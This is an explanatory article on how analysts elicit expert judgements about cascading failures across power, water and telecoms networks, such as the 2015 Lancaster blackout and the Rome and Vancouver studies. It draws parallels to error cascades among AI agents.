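# Expert elicitation of cascading and interdependent risks in infrastructure and AI agent ecosystems

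## Cascading risks and why experts are asked about them

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. Analysts use it when there are too few past data to estimate a risk directly, as with cascading risks. Power, water and telephone networks depend on one another, so a failure in one can cause failures in others, but large failures of this kind are rare and leave few records. AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal, often with tools and little supervision) can depend on one another in similar ways, and they have a much shorter history to learn from.

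In a simple cascade, a flood shuts down an electricity substation, and the pumping station and telephone exchange it powers stop working. Repair crews at the substation can then no longer call their control room, so the repair takes longer. These dependencies are ordinary. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo Benefits report*, on a British project that traces flood failures across energy, water and telecoms networks, lists substations that power pumping stations and telephone exchanges, and telephone lines that serve substations without a mobile signal.

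### The Lancaster blackout

Much of this happened in Lancaster, a city in north-west England, on the night of 5 December 2015. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) describes the events. A new flood barrier had kept the River Lune out of the city's main substation for most of that Saturday, but in the evening the river rose and extra pumps failed to hold it back. At 10.39pm the network company, the police and the fire service decided to switch the substation off before the water could wreck it, and 60,987 customers lost power. Most mobile phone coverage disappeared within an hour, because the base stations that transmit the signal run on local mains electricity, and those with backup batteries can last only an hour or two. Traffic lights, petrol pumps and card payments stopped. Unlike in the textbook chain, the wired telephone exchange kept working, because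 it had its own batteries.

A second failure then set back the repair. Three separate high-voltage lines and three transformers gave the substation some redundancy, but all three transformers fed a single busbar, a conductor where circuits meet. Almost all customers had power again by 3.30pm on Monday. Twenty-six minutes later the busbar, which had taken in water during the flood, failed catastrophically, and most areas lost power again. Engineers reconnected much of the substation in a new arrangement and had largely restored supplies by Tuesday evening.

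### Dependencies and kinds of failure

A dependency is a one-way link through which the state of one system affects another, while an interdependency is a two-way link through which each affects the other. Both definitions come from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as signs of how closely infrastructures connect. Lancaster's mobile base stations depended on the substation, but nothing in the Academy's account suggests that the substation depended on them.

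Many writers use "dependency" and "interdependency" as synonyms. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, objects that truly mutual dependency seldom occurs. Whether that is right depends on the level of analysis. Electricity and telecoms depend on each other as whole sectors, but a substation may power one telephone exchange and get its own line from another. An analyst who draws a two-way arrow between sectors can therefore model a loop that no actual pair of assets forms.

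A cascading failure is a failure in one system that causes failures in others, which may cause more. Power engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a series of failures within one grid. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail from one shared cause rather than from one another's failures. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and damages telephone and power lines in the same area.

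Lancaster had both kinds of failure at once. The mobile network went down because the substation did. Some landlines also went dead, but largely because flood water had soaked their connection boxes, which would have happened even with the power on. Someone with only a list of dead telephones could not have told these cases apart, yet they need different remedies, since a standby generator can power a base station but can't fix a wet connection box. The repair crews in the textbook chain illustrate another type, escalating failure, in which a disruption in one system worsens or prolongs a separate disruption in another.

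Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly also sorted interdependencies into four classes, which most later work has kept.

- Physical: one system needs the material output of another, as a pumping station needs electricity.
- Cyber: one system needs information that another carries, as a shop's card terminal needs a data connection.
- Geographic: a single local event can change the state of several systems because they stand close together.
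- Logical: the systems affect each other in some other way, usually through human decisions. Trains could still run through Lancaster on power from outside the blackout area, but the station closed at 4pm on safety grounds because its platforms had no lighting.

The last two classes, geographical and logical dependency, have drawn criticism. CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency* gives the standard example of a bridge that carries both telephone and power lines, and records the objection that this is simply a common-cause failure. If the bridge falls, neither line causes the other to fail, and repairing the power line will not restore the telephones. A model that linked the two lines by a dependency would therefore give wrong answers about both the failure and the recovery. Reilly, Baroud and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in interdependent infrastructure and their implications*,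 call logical dependency a catch-all and split it into several categories. They argue that human behaviour and bureaucracy influence these systems as much as component reliability does, and cite the Texas winter storms of 2021.

### The same terms for AI agents

These definitions also apply to an agent ecosystem, meaning many AI agents, run by one or several parties, that interact or rely on the same models, tools and services. Suppose a retailer's forecasting agent overestimates next month's demand for a product tenfold. A purchasing agent reads the forecast and places the order, and the supplier's agent books factory time to meet it. This is a cascading failure, in which the later agents work correctly from a wrong input. Now suppose a hundred firms run purchasing agents on the same AI model, which misreads one common invoice format. All hundred pay wrong amounts in the same week, although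 their agents have not exchanged any messages. This is a common-cause failure. A check on the forecast could have stopped the over-ordering, but checking messages between agents would not catch the invoice error. Using a mix of models might limit it.

The four classes of dependency also have counterparts among AI agents. Agents depend physically on electricity and computing hardware, and they have a cyber dependency on one another's outputs. Two agents in the same data centre have a geographic dependency, because one fire or flood could affect both. A company that suspends all its agents after one misbehaves creates a logical dependency among them.

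Unlike a pumping station, which visibly stops when it loses power, an AI agent with a wrong input may keep producing output that looks normal. Whoever questions the experts therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

### Why records fall short

Counting past cascades is the most direct way to estimate the probability of another, but Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, explain why this is hard for large power grids. Major blackouts are very rare. They share some features, such as successive outages and unstable voltage, but the precise path differs every time and depends on the particular grid and the judgement of individual control room staff.

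Decades without a major failure are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a grid had a 9.5% chance of a total shutdown every year, independent of other years, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of going thirty years without one (0.905 to the power of 30 is 0.05). A thirty-year record with no shutdowns is therefore consistent with a risk close to zero, but it does not firmly rule out one shutdown a decade.

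Simulation does not fill the gap. Operators have simulated power systems for decades, but Bell and colleagues point out that these simulations generally cover only a limited set of credible disturbances and that no model in use includes all the factors that determine whether a disturbance grows into a blackout. Many models leave out details that matter after the first minute or so.

The systems also change, so old records describe something that no longer exists. Lancaster's flood barrier was new, so estimates of the substation's exposure based on years of data from before the barrier was built would have been wrong. The river's peak flow that weekend, 1,742 cubic metres a second, was also the highest ever recorded on any river in England. The Energy Networks Association, the trade body of Britain's network companies, says in its summary of a project to extend CReDo that local grid companies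 hold extensive records of faults in extreme weather but expect such weather to become more frequent and more severe. It adds that much of the companies' knowledge about particular assets is held by experienced engineers and has not been digitised. *Strategic Innovation Fund*, a project page from UK Power Networks, one of those companies, reports that there is too little data to model how assets behave without experts.

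Ownership is a further obstacle because separate companies run the electricity, water and telecoms assets in a district, and they have commercial and security reasons to keep fault logs and network maps private. An analyst may see one company's failures but not their effects on other companies' networks. The companies themselves have not always looked for these effects. ITRC's *Interdependencies in infrastructure systems-of-systems*, from a British research consortium, reports that operators tend to assume the networks they rely on will keep working whatever happens. AI agents change faster than infrastructure, since a developer may replace the underlying model within months. The logs of what went wrong also stay with whoever ran the agents.

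### What experts can add

Experts have also seen few large cascades. The usual argument for asking them is that they know things about the individual parts of a system that the records lack. A protection engineer may never have lived through a national blackout but has dealt with overloaded lines and with equipment that tripped when it should not have.

Bell and colleagues judged that experts would find it very difficult to put a probability on a total grid shutdown and would do better with the intermediate steps. So they drew an event tree, a diagram that branches from a starting condition through successive events to an outcome. Theirs begins with low frequency, low voltage, overloads or oscillations and ends with the collapse of the whole system. The team looked to operational data for how often the starting conditions arise, and eleven experts spent a day and a half estimating the probabilities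 of the later steps.

This makes the questions easier, but it leaves the experts to work out part of the problem themselves. The tree contains events of the form "cascades leading to" a given result and does not specify which equipment trips or why, so each expert has to combine weather, the state of the equipment and the operators' behaviour into one answer. Two experts can give the same figure with different events in mind. The group discussion on the second morning turned up questions that some participants had misread. The team also acknowledge that trees of this type handle feedback loops poorly.

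### Three kinds of probability

Suppose that a severe flood has a 10% probability of stopping a substation. This is a marginal probability, the probability of one event taken by itself. Suppose too that if the substation stops, a nearby pumping station stops with probability 60%. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The probability that both stop is a joint probability, and it follows by multiplication:

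P(both stop) = P(substation stops) × P(pumping station stops, given that the substation has stopped) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

If the pumping station also has a 5% probability of stopping when the substation stays on, its marginal probability of stopping is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5%. An analyst who asked only for the two marginals and treated the events as unrelated would multiply 10% by 10.5% and put the probability that both stop at about 1%. The correct figure is 6%, nearly six times as large. That analyst left out dependence, the degree to which knowing one quantity or event changes the probabilities of another. In this example, learning that the substation has stopped raises the pumping station's probability of stopping from 10.5% to 60%. Without information about dependence, the marginals only limit the joint probability to a range.

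The 60% conditional probability doesn't show why the pumping station might fail when the substation does. It could be high because the station needs the substation's power, or because the same flood reaches both. An analyst can therefore misuse an expert's sound estimate, for example by assuming that a backup generator would lower the probability when flooding is the cause.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

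An expert may be unsure because of randomness in the world (aleatory uncertainty) or because of a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Study reduces only the second. Reilly and colleagues illustrate randomness with a pumping station, whose power supply varies with what the grid can provide, what the pumps demand and the state of the cable between them. Uncertainty about whether the cable exists is epistemic, because somebody built it but not everyone responsible for the station may know it is there.

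Bell and colleagues asked their experts for a central estimate of the probability of each step in the tree, and a range around it. If an engineer puts the pumping station's probability of stopping at 60%, with a range from 30% to 85%, the 60% is her estimate of how likely the station is to stop, and the width of the range shows how unsure she is of that estimate. Inspecting the site might narrow the range, while adding a backup generator would lower the probability itself.

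In practice, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the observer, since the failure of a corroded cable looks like bad luck to anyone who has not inspected it. Reilly and colleagues concede that the two kinds can merge once modelling begins, but defend the distinction because funders can use it to decide whether to pay for research or for better equipment.

### Quantities to elicit

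An exercise on cascading risk can ask for five sorts of quantity. The questions below are illustrations.

| Quantity | Power, water and telecoms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Which substation feeds this pumping station? | Which agents act on this agent's output? |
| Strength of a link | How much pumping capacity goes if mains power fails? | How often does the next agent use a wrong output without checking it? |
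| Failure probability | With half a metre of water on the site, how likely is the substation to stop? | How likely is the agent to produce a wrong output in a day's work? |
| Recovery time | How many hours pass before supply returns? | How long before someone notices the error and reverses its effects? |
| Dependence | If one substation floods, how likely is its neighbour to flood? | If one agent misreads a document, how likely is another on the same model to misread it? |

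The strength of a dependency is easy to overlook. Reilly and colleagues found that most published models treat a dependency as fixed and as either present or absent, whereas some real links matter only in extremes, such as peaks in customer demand. Strength can also change with the length of a disruption. A Lancaster base station with a two-hour battery hardly depended on the substation during a one-hour power cut, but depended on it completely during a thirty-hour one. Experts therefore can't give a single answer about the strength of that link unless the analyst specifies how long the power is off.

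## Mapping which systems depend on which

Analysts must identify a dependency before they can estimate its strength, and published studies often skip that first step. *Preliminary interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Popov and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of five years of research on power systems and the communication systems tied to them. Many of the surveyed studies analysed dependencies without explaining how the analysts had identified them, which gives the impression that the analysts knew them all from the start.

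The simplest way to find links is to ask each operator for a list of its suppliers and customers. In *Analyzing Cascading Effects among Critical Infrastructures*, Schauer, König and colleagues (2018) turn such lists into a directed graph, in which each point is an infrastructure and each arrow runs from a supplier to a customer. If a waterworks names a power station as its supplier, and the power station names a gas company, the graph contains a path from the gas company to the waterworks, even though neither mentioned the other. Since the supplier and the customer can both report a link, one may report a link that the other leaves out. Links that only one of them reports should be checked.

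The lists depend heavily on who fills them in. Austria's interior and defence ministries took part in the project behind this method, but no law obliges Austrian operators to give the ministries such information. Schauer and colleagues add that even when an operator is willing to share its network details, the person who answers may lack an overview or may do risk analysis on top of another job. However, they found that talking to the experts directly can reveal implicit dependencies.

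### Preliminary Interdependency Analysis

Every supplier has suppliers of its own, so a list of suppliers doesn't show where the map should end. Preliminary Interdependency Analysis, a method from Bloomfield and colleagues, uses a scenario to set the boundary. The analyst starts from a past incident, or from a question such as what would happen in a flood, and works out which systems it involves. The method has seven stages, which begin with quick, qualitative analysis and lead to a full simulation. A small firm could use the early stages alone to plan for disruptions. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the method to the power and telecoms networks around Rome.

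1. The analyst describes the infrastructures and a scenario. For Rome this was a real incident, in which a flood at a telecoms site cut communication between two control centres of the local power network. Two power networks and three telecoms networks had played a part, so the team drew the boundary around those five.
2. A first, simple model treats each network as a single service. The analyst records what each service needs and what it supplies, and marks the coupling points, where the output of one service enters another.
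3. The analyst opens up the services that need more detail and lists their components. The Rome model had 829, and each was either working or failed.
4. With the components in view, the analyst looks for further dependencies. Two services may run the same software and so catch the same virus, or may rent computing from the same cloud provider. In Rome, the general statement that telecoms equipment needs power became a chain. A power line feeds a building, the building feeds the routers inside it, and a battery or generator stands by.
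5. Each component gets a failure rate and a repair rate. Engineers from Siemens and Telecom Italia provided data for Rome. Where data were missing, the team made estimates and checked with the engineers that they were plausible.
6. The analyst can add physical rules, such as how electricity finds new routes when a line fails.
7. A computer simulates the whole system, with failures and repairs occurring at random. The Rome simulations covered 100,000 hours of operation, a little over eleven years.

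The analyst can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a bad assumption. Experts contribute mainly to the first five stages, and the map is largely complete after the fourth.

The strength of the links was the hardest thing to get from experts. In the Rome model, when one of a component's suppliers fails, the component's own failure rate rises by a factor α. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that eliciting α for each pair of components would be difficult and possibly infeasible, so they gave every pair the same α and ran the model with six values from 1 to 500. Between 1 and 150, the sizes of the cascades hardly changed. Failures are so rare, and repairs so quick by comparison, that even a component with a hundred times its normal failure rate will usually last until its supplier is working again. Higher values made cascades last longer. This suggests that experts' time may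 be better spent finding links than estimating their strength, at least in networks that engineers repair quickly. Strength may still matter, because the model handled the strongest links, such as a router's dependence on power, with fixed rules that α did not affect.

To test the effect of an incomplete map, they also built a second model that kept the telecoms networks in full but reduced the power network to the elements that directly feed telecoms sites. Each of these elements failed about as often as before, but independently of the others. No more than 11 telecoms components were down at once in this smaller model, while the full model produced much larger failures. The difference came from overloaded power lines, which could black out distant telecoms sites together. A panel of telecoms engineers who listed only their direct suppliers would draw a map very like the smaller model. Every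 arrow on it would be correct, but it would miss these larger failures. Diagrams of interacting AI agents could miss shared failures in the same way if they leave out the services the agents depend on.

### A desktop exercise in Norway

A workshop can produce a rough map in a day. *Reliability of expert estimates of cascading failures in Critical Infrastructure* (Abdelgawad and Gonzalez, 2019) describes a desktop exercise, in which people work through a fictional emergency around a table. Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection held it in Oslo on 12 June 2014, with 30 participants representing energy, transport, emergency and security services, water, finance, health and telecoms. In the scenario, a cyberattack completely disabled the core of the country's telecoms network for five days. The directorate asked participants how this would affect the critical functions in their own sector,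 and their detailed answers were later sorted into small, medium and large impacts.

The participants expected the telecoms failure to have a high impact on security services, finance, railways and air traffic, a moderate impact on health and other kinds of transport, and a low impact on water and energy. But they thought even minor disruption to energy would make the telecoms failure significantly worse.

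That last remark describes a loop from telecoms to energy and back, but the exercise produced no grade for it or for any other second-round effect. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez put this down to the short time available. The wording of the question probably contributed too, because a hospital manager asked how a telecoms failure would affect hospitals has no particular reason to mention what a struggling hospital would do to the ambulance service. The exercise therefore showed how one failed sector would directly affect six others, but not how those six affect one another.

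Ana Laugé's doctoral research in Spain, whose data Abdelgawad and Gonzalez reuse, was broader. She surveyed infrastructure managers about the direct effect of a failure in each of eleven sectors on each of the others, for six lengths of disruption. The average scores ran from 0 to 5. For a telecoms and computing failure of more than 24 hours, the effects on energy, on finance, and on public order and safety each averaged 4.3. The Norwegians had graded finance and security high but energy low. The two countries' grids may differ in how much they depend on telecoms and computing. Alternatively, the Spanish managers may have imagined the loss of all computing, including the energy companies' internal systems, while the Norwegians imagined the loss of a public network. A map built from one-word sector names can't be used to distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to write down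 exactly what has failed before anyone gives a score.

### Scoring every pair

Laugé's survey used pairwise scoring, in which experts judge every possible link between the systems on a list. They judge the effect of A on B separately from the effect of B on A, so a list of n items requires n(n − 1) judgements. Ten items require 90 judgements, and 24 require 552.

Turoff, Bañuls and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a Dynamic Scenario Model for the Interaction of Critical Infrastructures*, asked participants how each of sixteen infrastructure failures might affect the others, which required 240 judgements. Participants in the pilot trials needed about an hour and a half, or about 22 seconds per judgement, which leaves little time to think about how a natural gas leak might affect local government. The 829 components of the Rome model would form 686,412 pairs, which would take one expert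 about 4,300 hours at the same speed. Starting with the five services, as Preliminary Interdependency Analysis does, cuts the first round to 20 pairs. The analyst then needs to ask about components only where two services connect.

### Cross-impact analysis

Turoff and colleagues used cross-impact analysis, a form of pairwise scoring in which experts judge how one event changes the probability of another. Schauer and colleagues trace the method to a 1968 paper by Gordon and Hayward and note that Turoff published his own version in 1971.

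For the 2014 study, seven academics and emergency management professionals from several continents filled in an online survey. The survey covered sixteen events, each the worst outcome for one infrastructure or service, such as undrinkable water, blocked roads or a lack of emergency responders. Each event started with a probability of 0.5, which was meant to represent no evidence either way. The experts were then asked to assume that one of these events had definitely not happened, for instance that there was plenty of drinkable water. For each of the other fifteen, they could leave the probability at 0.5, lower it to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01, or decline to judge.

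A formula converts the answers into influence coefficients. López-Silva et al. (2015) give it as

P_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−G_i − Σ c_ik P_k))

where P_i is the probability of event i, c_ik is the influence of event k on event i, and G_i covers all influences from outside the list. The influence of undrinkable water on untreated sewage, for example, came out at 4.51. Ruling out the water problem removes 4.51 × 0.5, or about 2.26, from the sum, and the probability of untreated sewage falls from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + e^2.26), or 0.09.

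The most useful result was that having enough emergency responders lowered the probability of six other events, including fires and blocked roads, more than any other single improvement did. Turoff and colleagues also looked for pairs of events that strongly raise each other's probability, such as fires and a shortage of responders, and treated each pair as a small scenario.

The experts disagreed about much of the map. For 185 of the 240 links, at least one expert saw an influence and at least one other saw none, and for 73 there was no clear majority on either side. Turoff and colleagues maintain that the disputed links do not affect their main findings. For the follow-up, *Scenario Model for the Interaction of Critical Infrastructures* (2015), they had 20 experts make the initial estimates and asked six more to comment on some of the relationships.

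Turoff and colleagues report that the sixteen events explain about two-thirds of the total influence and that unlisted factors explain the other third. The formula and the survey design fix this split at two to one, whatever the experts answer. If every probability starts at 0.5, the sum in the formula has to be zero, so G_i must be minus half the total of the coefficients for event i. The survey only let experts lower a probability, so none of the coefficients is negative, and the listed events always have twice the influence of the unlisted factors.

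It is also unclear what the probabilities mean. Ruling out undrinkable water lowers the probability of untreated sewage to 0.09, but ruling out untreated sewage lowers the probability of undrinkable water only to 0.30. Both events start at 0.5, so ordinary conditional probabilities would be equal, because each would be 0.5 minus the probability that both events happen, all divided by 0.5. Some experts may have been thinking about causes and others about evidence. Drinkable water does not cause sewage to be treated, but it is good evidence that sewage has not got into the supply. Whatever the explanation, an analyst should not use these figures as conditional probabilities in a probability model.

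### The World Economic Forum's map

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* includes the best-known map of this kind, a network of 33 global risks with far more contributors. The network is based on a survey that the Forum ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025 among people in universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. The report defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources.

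Thirty-three risks make 1,056 directed pairs, too many for a general survey. The Forum gave each respondent ten risks, chosen at random. For each one, respondents were asked to select up to five other risks from the full list that it was likely to trigger. Of 1,302 usable responses, 934 matched at least one risk with one consequence. On average, then, at most about 280 people considered each risk.

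The Forum measures a risk's influence by counting all the links to and from it that respondents named, and a link's weight by counting how often they named it. It leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents named. A heavy line on the map therefore shows that many respondents named the connection, not how likely one risk is to trigger the other or how bad that would be.

If respondents chose five consequences at random from the 32 available, about 16% would pick each one, so links above the 25% threshold reflect more than guesswork. But the threshold also removes any link that only a small group of specialists knows about. A cross-impact study with seven specialists can record such a link, though in a group that small a single misunderstanding makes a large difference.

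### Finding two-step links

A map of direct links can also be used to trace indirect ones. Suppose telecoms equipment needs mains power, and a waterworks has its own generators but controls its pumps over the telecoms network. In the table below, a 1 means that a failure in the system on the left directly affects the system at the top.

| | Power | Telecoms | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | 1 | 0 |
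| Telecoms | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry for power's direct effect on water is 0. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the links that take exactly two steps. For power and water, the calculation combines the power row with the water column:

(0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

The result is the number of two-step routes from power to water, which here is one, through telecoms. Anyone can see this route on a sketch of three systems, but with eleven or sixteen systems, the multiplication reveals routes that people overlook.

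Abdelgawad and Gonzalez put Laugé's scores into a simulation to estimate how much these indirect effects add to the damage. Every sector begins at full operation, loses capacity while sectors it relies on are down, and recovers over an average of 72 hours. They simulated a telecoms failure with only its direct effects, then again with the indirect effects included. The indirect effects added nothing to the accumulated loss when the failure lasted two or six hours. They added between 8% and 19%, depending on the sector, when it lasted 24 hours, and between 16% and 44% when it lasted a week. The figures for two weeks were similar.

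Abdelgawad and Gonzalez conclude that the Norwegian experts may not have been able to account for the full effect of a five-day failure. This is plausible, since nobody can trace thousands of loops in their head. But the simulation compared two versions of one model, both run on expert scores, and did not compare any expert's estimate with a real outage.

### What the scores can support

The simulation also uses Laugé's scores as measurements, although a score from 1 to 5 only ranks dependencies by strength. An expert who scores one dependency 4 and another 2 thinks the first is stronger, but not necessarily twice as strong, so multiplying the scores can mislead.

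If one two-step route has scores of 4 and 2 and another has 3 and 3, the products are 8 and 9, so the second route seems stronger. But the same five grades could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 if the top grades stand for much larger effects. With the same expert answers, the first route would then score 5 × 2 = 10 and the second would still score 9, reversing the order. Averages have a similar weakness, because they assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Percentages from such a model, like the 44% above, are therefore much less certain than they look. The inoperability matrix, which a later section explains, avoids this problem by using proportions of lost output instead of grades.

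Scores can be enough for setting priorities among direct links. If every expert gives a link the top grade, it belongs at the top of the list however the grades are numbered. The early stages of Preliminary Interdependency Analysis have a similarly modest aim, which is to find dependencies and decide what to study in more detail. Scores are less reliable for ranking routes of several steps, because the numbering can decide the order. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with a few different numberings and keep only the priorities that appear every time.

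A priority list also depends on what the analyst wants to prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues ranked the Rome components by the share of time they were out of service, by their number of immediate neighbours, and by their likelihood of being part of a very large cascade. The rankings differed considerably. Some components were rarely out of service but very likely to be involved in the largest cascades, so a company that spent its money on its least reliable equipment could leave them untouched.

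### Links that experts leave out

Most experts work in one sector and report the links they deal with there. The telecoms engineers in the Rome example would know which power line enters their building, but probably not which other sites would lose power if a line across the city became overloaded. Since more telecoms engineers would not fill this gap, the analyst needs people from both sides of each coupling point, preferably in the same conversation, so that a power engineer can explain which sites tend to fail together.

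Other links are missing because they have no effect until something fails. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines and can overload them. A list of suppliers and customers would not connect these lines, because none of them supplies another. Backup equipment also hides links, as the batteries in Lancaster's base stations did for an hour or two. In the Rome model, a generator could run a telecoms centre for about 50 hours on average after mains power failed, so an engineer who has only seen short power cuts might leave the grid off the map. A study in Vancouver asked experts to estimate quantities like the length of a power cut.

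Laugé's survey asked about six lengths of disruption. Schauer and colleagues specify each link for the short, medium and long term, and let the definitions of those terms vary by infrastructure, because a short interruption for a food company may be a long one for a power company. Using three time frames roughly triples the number of questions, so it works best after a first round has removed the unconnected pairs.

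## Estimating how long services fail and how they recover

In some exercises, experts estimate how much of a service an event would knock out and for how long, rather than the probability of a failure. Infrastructure managers deal with outages and repairs at work, so they can answer in those terms, but few ever have to estimate the probability of a failure. Duration also matters because a failure spreads when it outlasts the next system's backup, as it did to Lancaster's base stations.

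Chang (2010), in *Infrastructure Resilience to Disasters*, gives another reason for asking about services. The level of service connects physical damage to its effects on people. Structural engineers describe infrastructure by its materials and design, and economists by its dollar value, but neither description shows who will be without water. The level of service also changes over time, which a single probability would not show. In a model of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake near Los Angeles, water flow fell to as little as 34% of normal after 24 hours, by which time the storage tanks had run dry. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, power and telecoms were out for a week, water and gas for two to three months, and the highways and port for about two years.

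### A battery and a power cut

Suppose a telephone exchange has batteries that last 8 hours. It works normally through a 6-hour power cut, but in a 12-hour cut it fails after 8 hours and stays down for the remaining 4. In general:

exchange outage = max(0, length of power cut − 8 hours)

Accuracy matters most when the expected outage is close to the life of the backup. Suppose a power engineer expects a 6-hour cut and it lasts 9 hours, a modest error for a damaged grid. A telecoms manager who relied on the 6-hour estimate would have predicted no disruption, but the exchange fails because its backup runs out before power returns. If the engineer had expected 1 hour and the cut had lasted 4, the same three-hour error would have made no difference to the exchange.

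Losing the exchange after 8 hours could in turn delay the repair crews and stretch a 9-hour cut to 12 hours.

A single best estimate can mislead even if it is right on average. If power cuts of 3, 5 and 10 hours are equally likely, the average is 6 hours, which the exchange would survive. But a 10-hour cut would take it down for 2 hours, so it has a one in three chance of failing. Experts who estimate duration therefore still need to give probabilities. The telecoms manager most needs to know how likely the cut is to last more than 8 hours, and the power engineer can't convey that with a single figure.

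### The Metro Vancouver study

Chang, McDaniels and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Disaster‐Resilient Cities*, asked representatives of infrastructure organisations in Metro Vancouver, Canada, how earthquakes and floods would disrupt electricity, water, healthcare and other systems. The hypothetical earthquake had a magnitude of 7.3. Participants estimated the disruption immediately after the event, after 72 hours and after two weeks, and described how their systems depended on one another.

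In *Towards Disaster Resilient Cities*, a doctoral student's summary of the study, Rao explains that each estimate covered both the severity of the disruption and its extent. With a single score, a complete loss of water in one suburb could look the same as low pressure across the whole region.

The participants then shared information across sectors and revised their estimates. A water manager, for example, first has to make an assumption about electricity, but can replace it with the power company's own estimate once that is shared. Rao reports that experts changed their judgements when they realised that a system was more important than they had thought or that they had overlooked a dependency, but he does not say how large the changes were. Both reasons would tend to make an estimate more pessimistic, since overlooking a dependency means leaving out one way for the service to fail.

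In the magnitude 7.3 earthquake scenario, the experts expected severe disruption to almost all infrastructure at first, and moderate disruption to many systems two weeks later. Chang and colleagues identify electric power, land transport and telecoms as the core sectors, and conclude that communication between sectors is vital for a shared understanding of the disruption. The experts' revisions partly support this conclusion, because they show that sharing information changed the experts' minds. They don't show that it made the estimates more accurate, because there was no real earthquake to compare them with.

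The choice of time points also limits what such a study can detect. In a 12-hour power cut, the exchange with the 8-hour battery is working at both 0 and 72 hours, so the study would miss its failure in between. San Francisco's earthquake planners follow recovery for much longer. *Lifelines Restoration Performance Project Review* (Strong, 2021) lists seven time points for each operator, from 0 hours to three years, but the second is also 72 hours. To trace short cascades, an analyst needs extra time points near when batteries, fuel and water tanks run out.

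### Fitting a recovery curve

A recovery curve shows what percentage of a service is working at each moment after an event. *Infrastructure Recovery Curve Estimation Using Gaussian Process Regression on Expert Elicited Data* (Cao, Miles and Choe, 2020) presents a method for drawing a complete curve from a few expert estimates. Experts estimate how many days will pass before 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the service is back, whereas the Vancouver experts estimated how much of a service would be working at a given time. Cao and colleagues consider their approach more intuitive than asking for the recovery level on, say, day 11.

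Each expert also estimates D, the earliest time when the service will be fully or almost fully restored. The analyst divides the other times by D to put every curve on the same scale. If an expert expects half the service after 5 days and all of it after 20, the halfway point is at 5/20, or 0.25. In a later, similar disaster, planners could keep the shape of the curve and ask experts only for a new D. Cao and colleagues suggest using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over anonymous rounds, to agree on D. To combine the other estimates, they suggest Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions.

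The method then fits a curve to the combined points by Gaussian process regression, which starts with a very large family of smooth curves and gives more weight to those that pass close to the experts' points. The weighted average of the curves is the estimate, and their spread provides an uncertainty band. Cao and colleagues also require each curve to stay between 0% and 100%. The curve must never fall, which excludes setbacks such as an aftershock.

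The band's width comes from two sources. The first is the gaps between the points, where many different curves would fit. The second is noise, written σ, which represents how far the experts' answers scatter around a common curve. A larger σ widens the band by allowing curves to pass further from the points. In principle σ covers both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, but Cao and colleagues treat the second as negligible by comparison. Five experts who give similar figures will therefore produce a narrow band, even if each of them is very unsure.

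Cao and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts, whose answers they generated by adding random noise to real recovery curves. The curves were for electricity in three Japanese prefectures after the 2011 earthquake, and for water and gas after the Kobe earthquake. At the lowest noise setting, roughly two-thirds of the answers were within a factor of 1.6 of the true time. With five experts, the typical error of the fitted curves was between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points of recovery. Using ten experts reduced it by less than half a percentage point.

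Those results depend on the experts' errors cancelling out. If all the experts wrongly believed that spare transformers were in stock, they would all underestimate the recovery time, and adding more experts would not help. The errors are also measured in percentage points, whereas a cascade depends on time. Where a curve climbs one point a day, an error of 3.4 points is an error of more than three days, far longer than the exchange's battery lasts.

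### Estimates from real people

In *Restimate*, Miles, Ly and colleagues used the method with real participants, who entered their estimates in an online tool. After 54 test sessions on a fictional city, they ran a pilot with 30 people (17 professionals and 13 students). The pilot used a severe earthquake scenario that San Francisco had developed for its planning. The table shows the average number of days participants expected before 95% of each service was restored.

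| Service | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 17 | 42 |
| Drinking water | 11 | 65 |
| Natural gas | 18 | 93 |

The professionals' estimates for water and gas are close to the two to three months that Kobe went without them, but their estimate for electricity is six times Kobe's one week. The students' estimate of 11 days for water looks optimistic, though a single past earthquake can't show which group was right about San Francisco. The students were about as confident as the professionals, so participants' confidence ratings would have been a poor guide to whose estimates to trust.

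The professionals also disagreed widely among themselves. The standard deviation of their estimates for water was about 60 days, almost as large as their average of 65 days. Miles and colleagues report that engineers expected water service to take 61 days to return and that professionals who were not engineers expected about 30. The second figure cannot be right, because the average for all professionals is higher than both. The numbers fit if the non-engineer group includes the students. In that case, the few professionals in it averaged about 75 days, longer than the engineers' estimate.

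The curves also differed in shape. According to Miles and colleagues, only engineers drew anything other than straight lines, although a page of the tool explained that recovery is rarely steady. The shape can affect whether a failure spreads to other services. If service recovers in a straight line over ten days, half of it is back on day five. With a fast start, half could be back on the first day, before many backup systems ran out.

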